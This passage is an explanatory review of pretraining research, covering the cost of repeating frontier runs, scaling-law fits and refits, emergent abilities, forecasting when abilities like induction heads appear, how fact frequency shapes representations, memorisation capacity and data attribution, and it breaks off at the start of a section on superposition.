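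Researchers can afford this with small models. One team ran a controlled experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights, changing how the pretraining text portrayed AI systems, at a cost of about 20,000 H100-hours. At 30 per cent utilisation, that would pay for roughly 500 billion tokens through a model of that size, under a tenth of what the smaller OLMo 3 read in pretraining. Grok 4's figure is about 12,000 times larger. Applying Epoch AI's overhead factors and a price of $2 per H100-hour to both gives:

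| | Experiment with 6.9 billion weights | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 20,000 H100-hours | 246 million H100-hours |
| Electricity | 26 megawatt-hours | 315 GWh |
| Chip rental | $40,000 | $490 million |
| Ten times over | $400,000 | $4.9 billion |

Ten training runs at Grok 4's price would have cost almost as much as OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Most of the cost of a run is the chips. At the electricity prices Epoch AI assumes, between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for one run costs $25 million to $62 million, or roughly 5 to 13 per cent of the total. Cheaper electricity would therefore do little to make repeated runs affordable.

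A large developer could physically repeat a frontier training run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and could in principle have repeated a run the size of Grok 4's in about six days. But it would have had to stop everything else, including ChatGPT. Companies also keep increasing the size of their largest runs as their fleets grow, so by the time a run takes up a small enough share of the fleet to repeat, the model it produced is no longer at the frontier. Repeating an old run with one factor changed could still teach researchers a good deal, but a company competing over the next model has little reason to do it.

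As a result, developers almost never repeat a frontier pretraining run with one factor changed. They usually see the outcome of one recipe and one seed, so they cannot tell directly whether a property of the model came from the recipe or from chance. They can repeat the later stages with less compute, as the OLMo team did with midtraining, though repeating post-training takes more as reinforcement learning's share of the compute grows. For most pretraining choices, frontier developers have to rely on results from much smaller models.

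## What scale predicts: loss, capabilities and their timing

A developer can use results from small models to try to forecast a large run's final loss, the model's score on a particular test, or the point in training at which it will acquire some ability. Loss is the easiest to forecast because it follows simple formulas over a huge range of scales. Scores on individual tests follow such formulas much less closely. Researchers have forecast the timing of an ability mainly in small models, and when they already understood how the ability worked.

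### Forecasting the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted one formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. After "the kettle began to", for example, the next word could be "whistle", "boil" or "leak". The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink as the model and the data grow, but more and more slowly. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) suggest in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features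 Bigram Model* that this pattern may come from the very uneven frequencies of words.

The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The DeepMind team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94$$

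At six operations per weight per token, the same compute could train a model four times as large on a quarter as much text. The formula predicts a higher loss, 1.98, for that model, so the smaller one should be better. DeepMind's earlier Gopher was such a model, with 280 billion weights and about the same training compute as Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

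Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models, with the number of weights growing as compute to the power 0.73. The DeepMind team put the exponent at about 0.5, which means increasing weights and training tokens in equal proportion. To compare the two recommendations, they trained a model with 4.7 billion weights and one with 2.8 billion, each on about 10²¹ FLOP. The smaller model, which followed DeepMind's recommendation, did better. Many of Kaplan's runs had used models with fewer than 100 million weights. The DeepMind data showed a slight curve in the relationship between compute and the best number of weights, so a line fitted to the smallest models gave a different exponent from one fitted to the largest.

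The DeepMind constants also had problems. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula.

| | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.37 |
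| Resulting loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

One of the lead authors later confirmed that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. It averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, so it stopped at a mediocre fit. The paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues became suspicious partly because the original error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

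The refit mostly supports the practical advice. DeepMind had estimated the best ratio of tokens to weights in two other ways, both of which gave about 20, and Chinchilla used 20. Only the original formula had disagreed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that the advice holds up. But the refit implies less room for improvement. Unlimited weights and text would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.25 under the 2022 constants, but by only 0.16 under the 2024 ones.

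Other scaling laws have similar weaknesses. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that differences in formula, training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. Newer formulas may do better. On one collection of training runs, the law in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models, although at the farthest extrapolation their errors were nearly equal. Developers can use these laws to plan a run with a familiar recipe, but they should trust them less the further the run goes beyond the data used to fit them.

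### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

An accurate loss forecast can miss a new ability, because loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 can be predicted only by adding three-digit numbers. A model that learns to add might cut its loss on those tokens from 6.9 to 0.1, which would lower its average loss by about 0.0007. By the 2022 formula, doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower the loss by about 0.03, some 40 times as much, so the drop from learning to add would not be noticeable on the loss curve.

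Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which test scores followed this pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so they argued that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until it reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion weights and about 10²³ FLOP.

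Developers can misjudge whether a larger model will gain an ability. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and 540 billion weights.

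The threshold for an ability isn't fixed, however. Wei and colleagues point out that better data, training methods or prompting can lower it. For example, further training to write out the intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition even in models with only 40 million weights.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's chance of being right may rise smoothly with scale while an all-or-nothing score stays flat and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves were smooth.

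Exact-match scoring shows how this can happen. Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if all ten are correct. If the loss on each token is $\ell$, the chance of getting that token right is $e^{-\ell}$ and the chance of getting all ten right is $e^{-10\ell}$. In this invented example, the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute | Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of ten correct tokens |
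|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 20 per cent | about 1 in 9 million |
| 10 | 0.80 | 45 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 82 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95 per cent | 61 per cent |

On a test of 100 questions, the first three models would score roughly 0, 0 and 2, so the scores alone would have given almost nothing to extrapolate from. Loss would have followed the same steady trend throughout.

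The jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum can't use one with nine correct digits. For that person, the model goes from useless to useful within a few steps. The example shows that a developer could have predicted this, but the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. If the final loss were 0.07 instead of 0.05, the model would get 50 per cent of the answers right instead of 61.

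Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six tasks, they found that the loss was improving even in models that scored no better than chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, though, because a model that picks its most probable option gets credit only once the right option becomes the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this mechanism in general terms, as a test that turns a smooth underlying score into pass or fail.

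Later work has not reduced everything to scoring. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* reports studies in which sharp jumps persisted under continuous measures. The 2025 work on small transformers found breaks in several continuous measures at the same time, including the vocabulary the model used and the length of its words. (A transformer is the design of stacked attention and feed-forward steps that OLMo 3 uses.)

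Whether a model acquires an ability can also depend on its random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models on addition, changing only the seed, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly, with few in between. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which group each model falls into. Frontier developers usually train one large model with one seed, so at best scale would let them predict the odds that it acquires such an ability.

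The word "emergent" adds to the confusion because it combines two claims, that an ability is absent at small scale and that it appears unpredictably or abruptly. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers physics, biology and the social sciences, defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack. McKenzie writes that nobody has established that such a property must also be unpredictable or appear abruptly. A language model's ability can likewise be absent at small scale and still be predictable, provided researchers measure something that changes before the test score does.

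### Forecasting scores on a test

Developers setting a training budget mostly want to know how well the model will perform after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered scores for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks and plotted them against the compute used to pretrain each base model. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of the models should fall below. The curve estimates the best score that current methods can usually get from a given amount of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about the pretraining compute of the larger OLMo 3, the estimated best scores are 83 per cent for following checkable instructions, 54 per cent for hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent for graduate-level science questions.

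They tested the method by fitting the curve to models from one span of months and checking it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. That still allows a large error, since at 96 per cent twice as many models beat the curve as intended. On the mathematics problems, newer models beat it much more often, as training methods improved without any increase in pretraining compute. Instruction following showed the same drift to a lesser extent.

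Compute improved the forecast less than one might expect. Averaged over the benchmarks, the curve missed its target share by 2.2 percentage points in the later periods, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered, which tests whether a forecast holds over a few months of progress but not whether it extends to models trained with more compute than any before. Base models were even less regular, and some scored lower than others trained with less compute.

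Another method forecasts a model's scores from the early part of its own training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to make this forecast, using 144 training runs of models with up to a billion weights. The network takes the scores from the first fifth of a run and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining four fifths. The usual approach assumes an S-shaped relationship between a model's average loss and its score on each task, but the paper argues that two models with the same average loss may be good at quite different things.

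Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped formula, even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula an advantage by supplying the true future loss. A version of their network given only average probabilities did worse than the full version, which supports their objection.

The formula's errors grew about fourfold on model families whose design, size or training data differed from those it was fitted to. The network did better, but its accuracy was uneven. On one set of yes-or-no questions its average error was 5.3 points, not far below the 7.0 from guessing the average score. When Hu and colleagues used it to choose which of two training set-ups would end up better, it was right 76.6 per cent of the time. The models in these tests had at most 12 billion weights. A developer must also complete a fifth of a run before making the forecast,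 which would cost about $98 million for a run like Grok 4's at the rental price used earlier.

Outsiders have had to forecast scores without any of this information. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that any model would reach by certain dates. Their average forecast was 57.1 per cent for June 2022 and 63.4 per cent for June 2023. Gopher had already passed the 2022 forecast with 60.0 per cent when Chinchilla reached 67.6 per cent in March 2022, passing the 2023 forecast 15 months early. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, and its extra 7.6 points came mainly from training a smaller model on more text, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute each model used would probably have missed them. This is one episode on one benchmark, so it can't show how far forecasters usually fall short, but it does show that a better use of the same compute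 can make a forecast wrong, much as better training methods did on Zhang and colleagues' mathematics benchmark.

### Forecasting when an ability appears

Researchers have to study training to predict when a model will acquire an ability. Developmental interpretability is the study of how structures form inside a model during training, usually by examining copies of the weights saved along the way. Its standard example is the induction head.

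Each attention step in a transformer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own weights, which help determine which earlier positions it draws on. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and, a page later, the model has just read "Mrs" again. An induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Okafor". More generally, if the text has contained A followed by B and A appears again, the head predicts B.

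This takes two heads in different layers, so a model with one layer normally cannot do it. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the vector at "Okafor" now records that "Mrs" came first. In a later layer, the induction head attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. To measure this behaviour, researchers feed the model a string of random tokens twice and check how much each token in the second pass attends to the token that followed its match in the first.

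In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly in training. They argued that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given. Later work attributes learning from worked examples in a prompt to a different set of heads. Accounts differ on when induction heads appear. The review of developmental interpretability puts the transition in Olsson's models at about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives 1 to 3 billion for the same work and cites other results as low as 64 million.

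Their experiments explain much of the spread. They trained small models, mostly with 50 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of passages in each batch ($B$) and the length of each passage in tokens ($C$). The number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form is close to:

$$N_{\text{tokens}} = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and the formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Adding model size to the formula did not improve it significantly. In this case, a developer can use two settings chosen before training starts to estimate when a structure will appear.

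The smaller OLMo 3 was trained on batches of 4,194,304 tokens, equivalent to 512 passages of 8,192 tokens. For this model, the formula gives about 900 million tokens, or roughly 214 of its 1.4 million pretraining steps. This is an extrapolation, because the passages are twice as long as the longest that Aoyama and colleagues tested.

Whether induction heads form at all depends on patterns in the data, not on scale alone. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 more models on artificial text, varying how often an earlier token reappeared and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When 10 per cent of tokens were such reappearances, their fitted boundary for induction heads to form was a follower that repeated about 37 per cent of the time. When only 1 per cent were, the follower had to repeat almost 90 per cent of the time. In text where each word was independent of the one before,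 induction heads did not form even with heavy repetition, at least on their main measure.

Their formula gives the same answer for every seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between seeds. This is a single-author preprint on small models, all run on one consumer graphics card, so it needs independent replication. The design is unusually strict for the field, because Howe publicly fixed the rules and pass marks before running the tests and reported the predictions that failed.

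Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings and different seeds. The models learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head forms first, and the step at which it passed a set strength predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977). It gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the way through training. A drop in the loss predicted the order equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

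A warning signal is useful only if it stays quiet when the ability isn't coming. Howe therefore trained 15 more models that could not acquire it, ten on text without repetition and five with a single layer, and none set off the alarm. He then fixed a forecast interval 300 steps wide and tried it on new set-ups:

| Set-up | Forecasts that held |
|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
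| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The rule needed revising because the warning time varied. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the signal consistently came after about 84 per cent of the training steps needed to reach the ability, so the revised rule predicts when the ability will appear by multiplying the signal's step number by roughly 1.19.

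Howe also designed a language to make his method fail, by making a previous-token head useful for ordinary prediction. In this language, the method gave false alarms for all ten models that could never acquire the ability. The false alarms disappeared when he also required a slight improvement in copying at the same moment. He was able to find this fix because he knew how induction heads work and could train models that were unable to form them.

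Three families of public models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, offer some support, since in each the previous-token head formed before the copying ability. But the Pythia models all acquired the ability between the same two public checkpoints, and each family has too few comparable runs to test forecasts for individual seeds. The smallest Pythia model also partly lost its induction heads late in training, so correctly forecasting when an ability appears would not guarantee that the finished model keeps it.

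Howe acknowledges that to use this alarm on a frontier model, a company would need to know the precursor of the ability it cares about, and nobody knows the precursors of most of the worrying abilities. The company would also need training runs in which the ability cannot form, to find out how often the alarm is false. He thinks companies could do such runs at any scale by removing the relevant training data, but at frontier scale each one would cost about as much as the run it was meant to check.

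## How the frequency of facts in the data shapes representations

Induction heads form only if the training text contains enough repetition. Repetition also affects which facts a model encodes, and in what form. The most detailed evidence comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which compared the internals of three open models with counts of how often pairs of names appeared together in the training text.

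### Facts as linear maps

The facts in their study have a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays the" and "trumpet". When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its vector at "Davis" in a middle layer encodes the subject. Call this vector $s$. The vector at "the" after the last layer, $o$, determines the next token. Many layers of attention and feed-forward steps lie between the two, so there is no obvious reason for a simple formula to connect them. For some relations, though, one formula comes close for nearly every subject:

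$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

This formula is a linear relational embedding (LRE). $W$ is a grid of numbers, $b$ is a fixed vector and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. All three stay the same whichever musician the sentence names. To find $W$, researchers calculate how much each number in $o$ would change if each number in $s$ rose slightly, then average the results over eight examples of the relation. In one dimension, this would replace a curve with a straight line of the same slope. The slope tends to be too small, which $\beta$ corrects.

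To test an LRE, Merullo and colleagues use it to edit the vector at "Davis" in a way that should change the answer to "guitar", then check whether the full model outputs "guitar". The LRE's causality score is the share of edits that work. A high score means the LRE describes something the model uses to produce its answers, not just a pattern that fits them.

### How often a pair must appear

The team studied 24 relations involving about 10,000 names in three models. Two were early OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, whose exact training batches are public. For these, the team counted every training sequence that contained both names of a pair, across roughly 2 trillion tokens, which took 900 processors about a day. They also tested these models at eight points in training. The third model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights. Its batches weren't available, so the team counted pairs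 in whole documents, which gives slightly higher counts.

In the OLMo models, a relation's causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of times its subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Above a certain average co-occurrence count, the LRE was nearly perfect, with causality above 0.9. The last column below shows how much text a model would need to reach that count if a relation's pairs co-occurred once per billion tokens on average.

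| Model | Average co-occurrences needed | Training text at one per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | about 1,000 | 1 trillion tokens |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | about 2,000 | 2 trillion tokens |
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | about 4,000 | 4 trillion tokens |

A training run of 200 billion tokens would contain only about 200 such co-occurrences, so the larger OLMo would never reach its threshold. Its developers could reach it by including five times as much text that mentions these pairs. The timing of the co-occurrences seems to matter little, since relations with very common pairs already had strong LREs after 41 billion tokens.

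The thresholds apply to a relation's average co-occurrence count, so they are a poor guide to any single pair. If one pair out of 100 co-occurs 100,000 times and the others ten times each, the average is about 1,010, even though 99 of the pairs are rare. Some relations form good LREs below the threshold. A model can also recall facts that it doesn't encode this way. For example, the larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, although the LRE's causality was only 44 per cent and the pairs had co-occurred 21 times on average.

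Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequencies and retrain a model, so they cannot show that frequency causes the linear form. Common pairs may also appear in clearer sentences or belong to relations that are easier to learn, and either could explain it. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size, especially since two share their training data.

Other research suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, studied the smaller OLMo 3. Their LRE for a country's capital matched the model's own answer 87.5 per cent of the time, but their LRE for a person's father did so only 7.5 per cent of the time. They could largely predict which relations would do well without using the relation. They estimated which words the model was likely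 to produce after each subject and the neutral words "is known for", then checked how highly the model's eventual answer ranked among them. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the LRE's success.

This suggests that an LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. The answer might become prominent because it often appears with the subject in the text, which would make the two findings compatible. The number of possible answers also matters. The LRE for the gender of a name did better than predicted, probably because there were only two.

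A weak LRE doesn't prove that the model lacks a linear encoding. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes probes, which are small linear models trained to read facts from the subject's vector. The probes used many more examples per relation and found a linear signal in all five models tested, where an earlier method based on a few examples had found none.

### Inferring the data from the model

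Merullo and colleagues also tested the relationship in reverse. They used the LRE scores, the language model's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the right answer to train a statistical model that estimates how often a name appeared in the training text. For relations not used in the fitting, about 70 per cent of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the truth. Its typical error was a factor of about eight, compared with nearly 70 without the LRE scores.

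A version of the method fitted on OLMo was also used to estimate how often terms appeared in GPT-J's training data, without any information about that data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65 per cent of objects, compared with 31 per cent for always guessing the average frequency. It estimated that "Australia" appeared 3.0 million times, and the true count was 3.6 million. But it estimated nearly a million for the constellation Boötes, which appeared 2,817 times. For Princess Diana, who appeared 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. It was barely better than guessing at how often two names appeared together. Outsiders could use this method to check roughly whether a company's undisclosed data covered a topic, but not to reconstruct the data.

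### From popularity to the right answer

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, did change the frequencies and retrain, for a different kind of task. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by comparing the areas, or by picking the country that appears more often in its training text or the one the question names first or last. Picking the more frequent country gives the wrong answer here, because France appears about three times as often as Brazil. It is still a reasonable first guess, because larger countries tend to appear more often.

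At each saved stage of training, the team fitted a simple statistical model to predict the language model's choices from the countries' frequencies, their order in the question and their true areas. The factor that mattered most to these predictions showed which strategy the language model was mostly using. Small models with 163 million weights relied first on frequency, then on order, and then on true area.

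The team trained these models on natural text mixed with varying amounts of text that states such comparisons correctly:

- With no such text, or with 0.01 per cent, the models settled on position and never learned to compare.
- With 0.1 per cent, they went through all three phases.
- With 1 per cent, they skipped the position phase.

The popularity phase was almost identical in every case. It nearly disappeared when the team selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often, and the models then learned the right method sooner. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, but selecting text by country also changes its topics, and the team could not fully separate the effect of topic from that of frequency.

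The same order appeared in the OLMo 2 models, which were trained only on natural text. After 9 billion tokens, the 32-billion-weight model relied mainly on popularity in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where popularity usually gives the wrong answer. This model began to compare countries' areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-weight model did so after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion-weight models never did. Chan and colleagues did not alter the data for these larger models, and a single type of question may not represent other tasks.

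### Changes in influence and the cost of copies

A document's effect can also depend on when the model reads it. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each batch moves the weights towards their final values. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights before an update and $\theta^*$ for the final weights, the influence of the update is:

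$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

If a model's two weights start at (0, 0) and end at (3, 4), an update from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reduces the squared distance to the final weights from 25 to 13, so its influence is 12. An update that moves the weights farther from their final values has negative influence.

The researchers applied a version of this measure to individual passages in 18 training runs of Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Literature was relatively more influential early in training, and science and computing text later. Near the end, 8 to 10 per cent of passages in the run they examined most closely pushed the weights away from their final values. The shift towards science and computing text offers some support for saving much of the mathematics and code for midtraining, but developers can't tell from movement towards the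 final weights whether a passage improved the model. The shift from literature to science also did not appear consistently when the researchers measured influence on the loss for particular kinds of text instead.

Repeated documents cause a different problem, and for more capable models a translation partly counts as a repeat. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 web texts into Chinese, French and German and compared the weight changes that each text and its translation would cause. In small models, the changes were no more alike than those from two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they pointed in similar directions.

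The researchers estimate how many independent documents a collection is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, $K$ is the number of distinct meanings among them, and $\rho$ measures, from 0 to 1, how similarly documents with the same meaning change the weights. A collection of 10 million documents with only a million distinct meanings is equivalent to about 5 million independent documents when $\rho = 0.1$, as in a weak model, but only about 1.1 million when $\rho = 0.8$.

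Near-copies also become much more common as collections grow. In samples from a set of 192 million web documents, near-copies increased faster than smaller samples had suggested once the sample size passed about 10 million documents. In a collection of model-written text, this happened at about 1 million documents.

In tests that trained models on limited pools of documents with repeats, loss barely rose for the smallest models but rose more as model size increased. Developers who extrapolate from small runs could therefore underestimate a large model's loss. However, the largest model tested had only 344 million weights. The tests also used exact copies to stand in for texts with similar meanings, so the results represent a worst case.

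Models need to see facts repeatedly, but each extra copy of the same document adds less. Merullo and colleagues' counts do not distinguish between a thousand copies of one page and a thousand different pages that mention the same pair, so developers can't tell from the thresholds which kind of repetition they need.

### Memorising and generalising

Frequency matters partly because a model can store only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits of information, so a sequence carried 704. Random text has no general patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memory. As the number of sequences grew, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at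 about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

They then used ordinary web text, and models given little of it mostly memorised it. As the information in the text approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions on new text got worse, but they improved quickly once the text exceeded capacity. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model having to use what passages have in common when it lacks room to store each one separately. With enough text, the model could complete passages it had trained on no more often than new ones. The researchers had removed duplicates, so these results are little evidence about passages that appear many times.

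At 3.6 bits per weight, the smaller OLMo 3 could store about 25 billion bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes. If its loss were 2, it would fail to predict about 2.9 bits per token, or about 17 trillion bits across its 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens. That is nearly 700 times its estimated capacity. The capacity estimate is a large extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured models with at most 20 million weights.

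A rough calculation suggests why models retain common facts over rare ones. Suppose that storing a pair takes 30 bits and reduces prediction error by 5 bits each time the pair appears. Storing a pair that appears 1,000 times then saves 5,000 bits in total, while storing one that appears ten times saves only 50. When the model has room for only one of them, storing the common pair reduces prediction error far more.

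Estimates of how many bits a model can store per weight vary with the task and the amount of training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels, while *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports 2.5 to 3.3 for facts about people. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity also depends on how often each fact appears in training, with 2 bits per weight at 1,000 exposures but only 1 at 100. Despite this spread, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual capacity to estimate how many weights closed models have.

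Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the usual assumption that a model's capacity grows in proportion to its number of weights. They trained one-layer models on up to about 50,000 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers. The vector length needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This may be possible because a modest number of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which lets features overlap. But their weight count left out the table of token vectors, which grew as they added facts, so the result doesn't yet show that a large model could hold far more facts than the usual estimates suggest.

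### Tracing an output back to its sources

Influence functions, the classic method for tracing a model's answer to its training documents, estimate how the answer would change if one document had been missing from training. An exact calculation needs a table of how every weight's gradient depends on every other weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Approximations exist, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the calculation intractable at the size of its own model, Steerling. Steerling's developers instead look for training passages whose representations are similar to the answer's, though these passages did not necessarily cause the answer.

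In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model slightly towards and away from its own answer and see which training passages' losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods but still describe data attribution as an open problem.

Finding a training document that supports an answer is easier than showing that the document caused it. OLMoTrace can find supporting documents across web-scale training data, according to *Prototype Language Models* (2026), but even this kind of search is unreliable. In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier trained nine models further on invented encyclopedia articles, so they knew which article contained each answer. Their method ranked the right article in its top ten about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for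 the best ordinary search method.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the training passages with the most influence on a factual answer often don't state the fact. These passages may instead teach the model what kind of answer a question needs.

Training text, including text about AI, can affect a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. The surest way to check such an effect is to change the data and retrain. Coalson and colleagues did this for toxic language, using influence functions to rank the documents in a billion tokens of web text for a model with 160 million weights. Removing the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of them reduced it by a third but made the model's perplexity 21 per cent worse.

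The ranking had mixed toxic passages with harmless ones that shared common words or contained a single odd token. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only 2 per cent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. The same choice of tokens worked for models with up to a billion weights. Matlin and colleagues note that every test used the same web text, so developers cannot yet assume that the pattern would hold for other text.

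## Superposition: how models store more features than they have dimensions

How often a fact appears in the training text affects whether a model stores it, but the model also has to fit everything it stores into vectors of fixed length. The smaller OLMo 3 model has to represent roughly 100,000 tokens, as well as people, places and grammatical properties, in 4,096 dimensions. It can give each one a direction only through superposition, with many of the directions overlapping. The overlaps cause errors, which may explain a good part of why larger models have a lower loss.

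### Two features in one number

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, each present (1) or absent (0), have to share a single number, so the model stores the difference between them:

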